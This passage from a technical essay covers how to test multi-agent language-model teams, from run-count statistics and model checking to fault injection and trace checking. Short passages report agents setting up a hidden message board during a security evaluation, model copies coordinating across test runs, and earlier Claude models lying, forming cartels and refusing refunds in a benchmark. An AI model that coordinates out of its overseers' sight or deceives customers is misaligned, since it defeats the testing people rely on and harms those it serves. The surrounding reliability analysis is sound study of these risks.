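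Random test runs quickly expose bugs that occur under common orderings of events, but they rarely expose bugs that need precise timing. The gate in the format example copies each file before testing it. Suppose a programmer leaves out the copy, and the gate takes a millisecond between testing a file and adding it to the product. If an agent overwrites its file at a random moment within ten minutes, the overwrite will fall within that millisecond about once in 600,000 runs.

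Testers also struggle to tell how much of a team's behaviour their tests have covered. With ordinary programs, they can at least measure how much of the code the tests have run. *FLARE* (2026), which describes a testing tool for agent teams, reports that no known work formally describes the range of things such a team might do.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a team fails in a share p of its runs. The chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

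p ≈ 3/N,

so after N clean runs an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. A claim of one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean runs, and a claim of one in a million needs about three million. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

Estimating a probability, such as the chance that format A wins, takes a different calculation. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of runs that is always enough to come within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence:

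N = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so a team of 10,000 needs no more runs than a team of four, but each run takes more computation. A laptop can simulate the format rules 18,400 times with a thousand agents, which takes roughly half a billion meetings. Repeating OpenAI's 10,000-agent proof search 18,400 times would take about 2.4 quadrillion tokens, and 185 years if the runs were done one after another.

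Counting each agent as a separate run doesn't solve this problem. Ten thousand agents working for 300 rounds produce three million chances to deviate. If no agent deviates and their errors are independent, each agent's deviation rate is probably below one in a million per round. But the engineer has seen only 300 rounds, so a fault that affects all the agents at once could still occur as often as once in a hundred rounds.

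Separate runs may not be independent either. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes two cases in which agents communicated when their testers meant them to work alone. OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board during a security evaluation, and copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. If agents in a thousand runs share a message board, those runs may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent ones.

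### Statistical model checking

A statistical model checker automates these calculations. It runs a simulation repeatedly, evaluates a formula or a quantity in each run, and stops when the estimate is as precise as the engineer specified. It doesn't require a description of the simulation's inner workings, so the simulation can include a language model.

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, tried this on a classic model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. One of the roughly 320 agents used a small language model to judge which neighbours were similar, while the rest used an ordinary rule. The tool estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals no more than 0.1 wide.

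Twenty simulations gave enough precision, with or without the language model. Hoeffding's bound would have required about 740 for the same precision because it covers the most variable case, but these runs varied little. The 20 simulations took about 2 seconds without the language model and about two and a half hours (8,917 seconds) with it. If all 320 agents had consulted the model in turn, the same test would have taken about a month.

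Blando and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. However, one agent makes up only 0.3% of the population, so the test would probably have missed an agent that always answered wrongly, unless its moves disturbed many others. They learned more about the model itself from a less demanding check, in which they gave four sizes of the model a few simple classification tasks. The two smallest gave wrong answers or got stuck.

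Another way to reduce the number of test runs is to learn a small model from recordings. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a tool that turns records of an agent's actions into a Markov chain, a table of states with the probability of moving from each to the next. A checker can then calculate the chance of reaching a bad state without running the agent again. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the table, and recordings contain little data about states the agent has rarely entered.

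### A billion-to-one guarantee

Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

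Combining less reliable parts could avoid the wait if the parts fail independently. For example, if three separately written programs vote and each fails once in a million executions, two of them should fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But Butler and Finelli show that independence is hard to check. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

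Butler and Finelli also report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of one language model have more in common than separate teams of programmers do, so three agents that review the same file may add much less protection than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest.

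Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. A modest level is enough for many agent teams. A customer who can accept one unusable set of files in a thousand deliveries needs evidence from about 3,000 runs without a failure, which a small team could complete.

The argument doesn't show that formal verification produces more reliable software. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment could compare the two approaches at such low failure rates. At those rates, the case for proof has to rest on its reasoning and on how well its assumptions fit the system.

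### From ten agents to a thousand

The formulas for the number of runs apply to teams of the size that the engineer tested. Suppose that in any given run, each pair of agents has a chance of one in 100,000 of deadlocking and stopping the whole team. An engineer who runs 300 tests at each size would see this:

| Agents | Pairs | Share of runs that fail | Chance that all 300 tests are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
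| 10 | 45 | 0.045% | 87% |
| 40 | 780 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 99% | Practically zero |

A test with ten agents that found no failures would be correct and statistically sound, yet the team of a thousand would almost never finish. Testing with 100 agents would reveal the problem, and an engineer who knew that the failures came from independent pairs could extrapolate to a thousand. But that extrapolation relies on a model of how the team fails, and the model needs its own evidence.

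A cutoff, a limit theorem or a stability condition can support extending test results to larger populations when its assumptions hold. Without one, results from several sizes can show a trend but can't rule out a change at the next size. In the naming game, for example, one outcome became practically certain only at about 10,000 agents.

Developers seldom test groups of agents before releasing a model. Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models. Apart from some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

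That evaluation also shows how changing a model can make old test results useless. Earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in it. Anthropic attributed this to certain parts of their training, left those parts out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. The change was an improvement, but anyone relying on tests of the earlier models would still have predicted Opus 4.8's behaviour wrongly.

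A new prompt can matter as much as a new model, as the clinic agents' firmer instructions showed. After either change, earlier clean runs no longer count towards the total. If the model changes every two months and the claim needs 3,000 clean runs, the engineer must complete 50 runs a day to finish before the next update. Blando and colleagues ran their models locally partly so that no outside company could change them during the experiment.

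### Replaying a run exactly

Testing has one large advantage over proof in that it can run the real agents and the real harness. A proof about a folder of database changes might assume that every file has its own name. Meiklejohn found this assumption was false after running two agents that both chose the number 267. The main difficulty with testing is making rare events happen often enough to see them. Distributed systems engineers have three well-developed techniques for this.

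Deterministic simulation runs the harness with a simulated clock and network, and derives every random choice from one starting number, the seed. The same seed always produces the same run, so an engineer can replay a failure exactly. The simulator skips waiting periods by moving the clock forward. If it completes a thousand runs a second, three million runs take 50 minutes. Developers of the database FoundationDB put each proposed change through hundreds of thousands of simulated tests before anyone reviewed it.

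Language models don't fit easily into such a simulator. The simulator can replay their recorded replies, but only while every prompt stays the same. If messages arrive in a new order, an agent's prompt changes and has no recorded reply. The engineer then has to call the real model, which is slow, or use a stand-in that replies at random. Random stand-ins are good for testing the gate, which should be safe whatever an agent submits, but they can't be used to measure how often a real agent submits the wrong format.

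### Causing faults on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe for testers to wait for. Fault injection causes them deliberately. In the faulty gate, a tester could pause the program for ten seconds between testing a file and adding it, and overwrite the file during the pause. The bug would then appear on the first run instead of once in 600,000 runs, though the test wouldn't show how often it occurs in normal use. Wu, Pan and Huang's tool Legolas injects subtle faults at rare moments, and it found 20 new bugs in six distributed systems that their developers had already tested extensively.

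Meiklejohn's tool Filibuster does this for microservices, the small programs that together make up many websites. It runs an existing test, records every call between services, and repeats the test with those calls failing one at a time and in combination. *Dynamic Reduction* (Meiklejohn, 2021) reports how many of these tests were needed for imitations of two companies' systems. For Audible, 31 of 69 tests were enough, because its services form chains and a distant failure affects each service only through its neighbour's reply. For the Netflix home page, where one service calls many others directly, 1,603 of 1,606 tests were still needed.

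A planner that collects results from many workers resembles the Netflix page. If each of 10 workers can fail, there are 1,023 possible combinations of failures, and with 20 workers there are more than a million.

*Resilient Microservice Applications, by Design, and without the Chaos* (Meiklejohn, 2024) describes a less smooth trial at a large American food delivery company. Of 39 tests of one service, fewer than expected failed under injected faults. Many didn't check that the service had made the calls it was supposed to make, so they could pass even if those calls failed. The tests also generated new user numbers each time, which made it hard for Filibuster to recognise the same call in two runs, as its exhaustive search required. Language-model agents vary much more from run to run than these tests did.

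Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, applied the idea to three agent teams with two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They injected up to 15 types of fault and measured what share of the tasks that a team had solved without faults it could still solve:

| Injected fault | Team | Tasks still solved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, circular or misdirected messages | MetaGPT | More than 93% |
| Plans that can't work | MetaGPT | 56% with GPT-5, 44% with DeepSeek-V3 |
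| Invented facts | MetaGPT | 45% with GPT-5, 23% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| An instruction to trust other agents blindly | MetaGPT | 0% |
| An instruction to trust other agents blindly | Table-Critic | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

MetaGPT handled message faults well because its ordinary code filters out duplicates and detects cycles. A verifier can prove that this kind of protection works. No such code protected the team from a bad instruction, and in Table-Critic the stronger model did much worse, apparently because it followed the instruction more strictly.

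Each figure comes from a single run per task, so small differences are unreliable. A task that a team solves half the time may succeed in one run and fail in the next, even with no fault. Such variation can't explain a fall to 0% for MetaGPT, which solved at least 89% of its tasks without faults.

Some failures occur without any injected fault, so a tester who only broke the network would miss them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents sent each other the right information but often failed to combine it into the right answer. As teams grew, the overhead of coordinating eventually cancelled the benefit of working in parallel.

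### Checking recorded runs against the specification

Trace checking compares a log of a real run with a formal specification. In the format example, the rules allow agent 2 to hold A, then become undecided, then hold B. If a complete log showed agent 2 going straight from A to B, the checker would report a violation.

Logs are often incomplete. If the harness records only decided formats, a direct jump from A to B and a permitted change through the undecided state both appear as "A, then B". The checker accepts a log if any permitted run fits it, so it would miss the jump. More detailed logs make the check stricter and usually faster.

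Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, compared logs from running programs with the programs' specifications and found mismatches in every program they tried. They stress that the method gives no formal guarantee. It also doesn't check liveness (whether something eventually happens), because every log is finite, so it can't show that a team of agents converges or that it never will.

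Microsoft used the method on the Confidential Consortium Framework, software that keeps a tamper-proof record on several machines. In Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, a combination of trace checking, model checking and simulation of the specification found six serious bugs before they harmed any customer. Three findings show what ordinary tests can miss:

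- Existing tests had already triggered one of the bugs, which could delete entries that should have been permanent. The tests passed because they didn't check for this, but the log didn't match the specification.
- The engineers' first repair of another bug passed every test, and they added it to the code. Months later, a simulation of the updated specification showed that the repair was itself unsafe.
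- When the set of machines changed, the software counted votes across the old and new sets together instead of requiring a majority in each. It had caused no harm because operators happened to add and remove machines one at a time.

An agent team that adds workers during a run could easily have a bug like the last one. The comparison also led to corrections in the specification, which had errors that the code didn't. Setting up trace checking for the main protocol took about two months of an engineer's time, much of it spent improving the checking tool. A harness for language-model agents could use the same method, because the log only has to record what the harness did, not why an agent asked for it.

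### Putting proof and testing in order

For a team of 10,000 agents that must deliver files in format A, it makes sense to start by proving that the registrar never changes its record and that the gate never accepts the wrong format, for any number of agents. Testing then doesn't have to cover the rarest and most damaging failures, and the proof produces an exact list of its assumptions.

The engineer then measures the agents' pass rate on files that have already failed, say, three times, because an average pass rate can hide files that never pass. If half of all attempts pass, one file in eight fails three times, so collecting the 740 such files needed to estimate the rate within 0.05 takes about 5,900 files.

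The engineer can next test the assumptions that connect the proof to the running system by injecting faults, looking for routes into the product that bypass the gate, and checking the logs against the specification. The engineer can inject faults by crashing the registrar, duplicating messages, and overwriting files while the gate is testing them.

Finally, the engineer runs the whole team at several sizes, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and writes down a prediction before each run. The spread of the results matters as well as the average. If each of 1,000 files has a 10% chance of failing its first check, and the failures are independent, about 80 to 120 should fail in nearly every run. If no files fail in nine runs and all 1,000 fail in the tenth, the average is still 100 per run, but the agents are making the same mistake.

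When the supplier updates the model, the engineer has to repeat the measurements and rerun the team, but the proof about the gate still holds as long as the gate hasn't changed.
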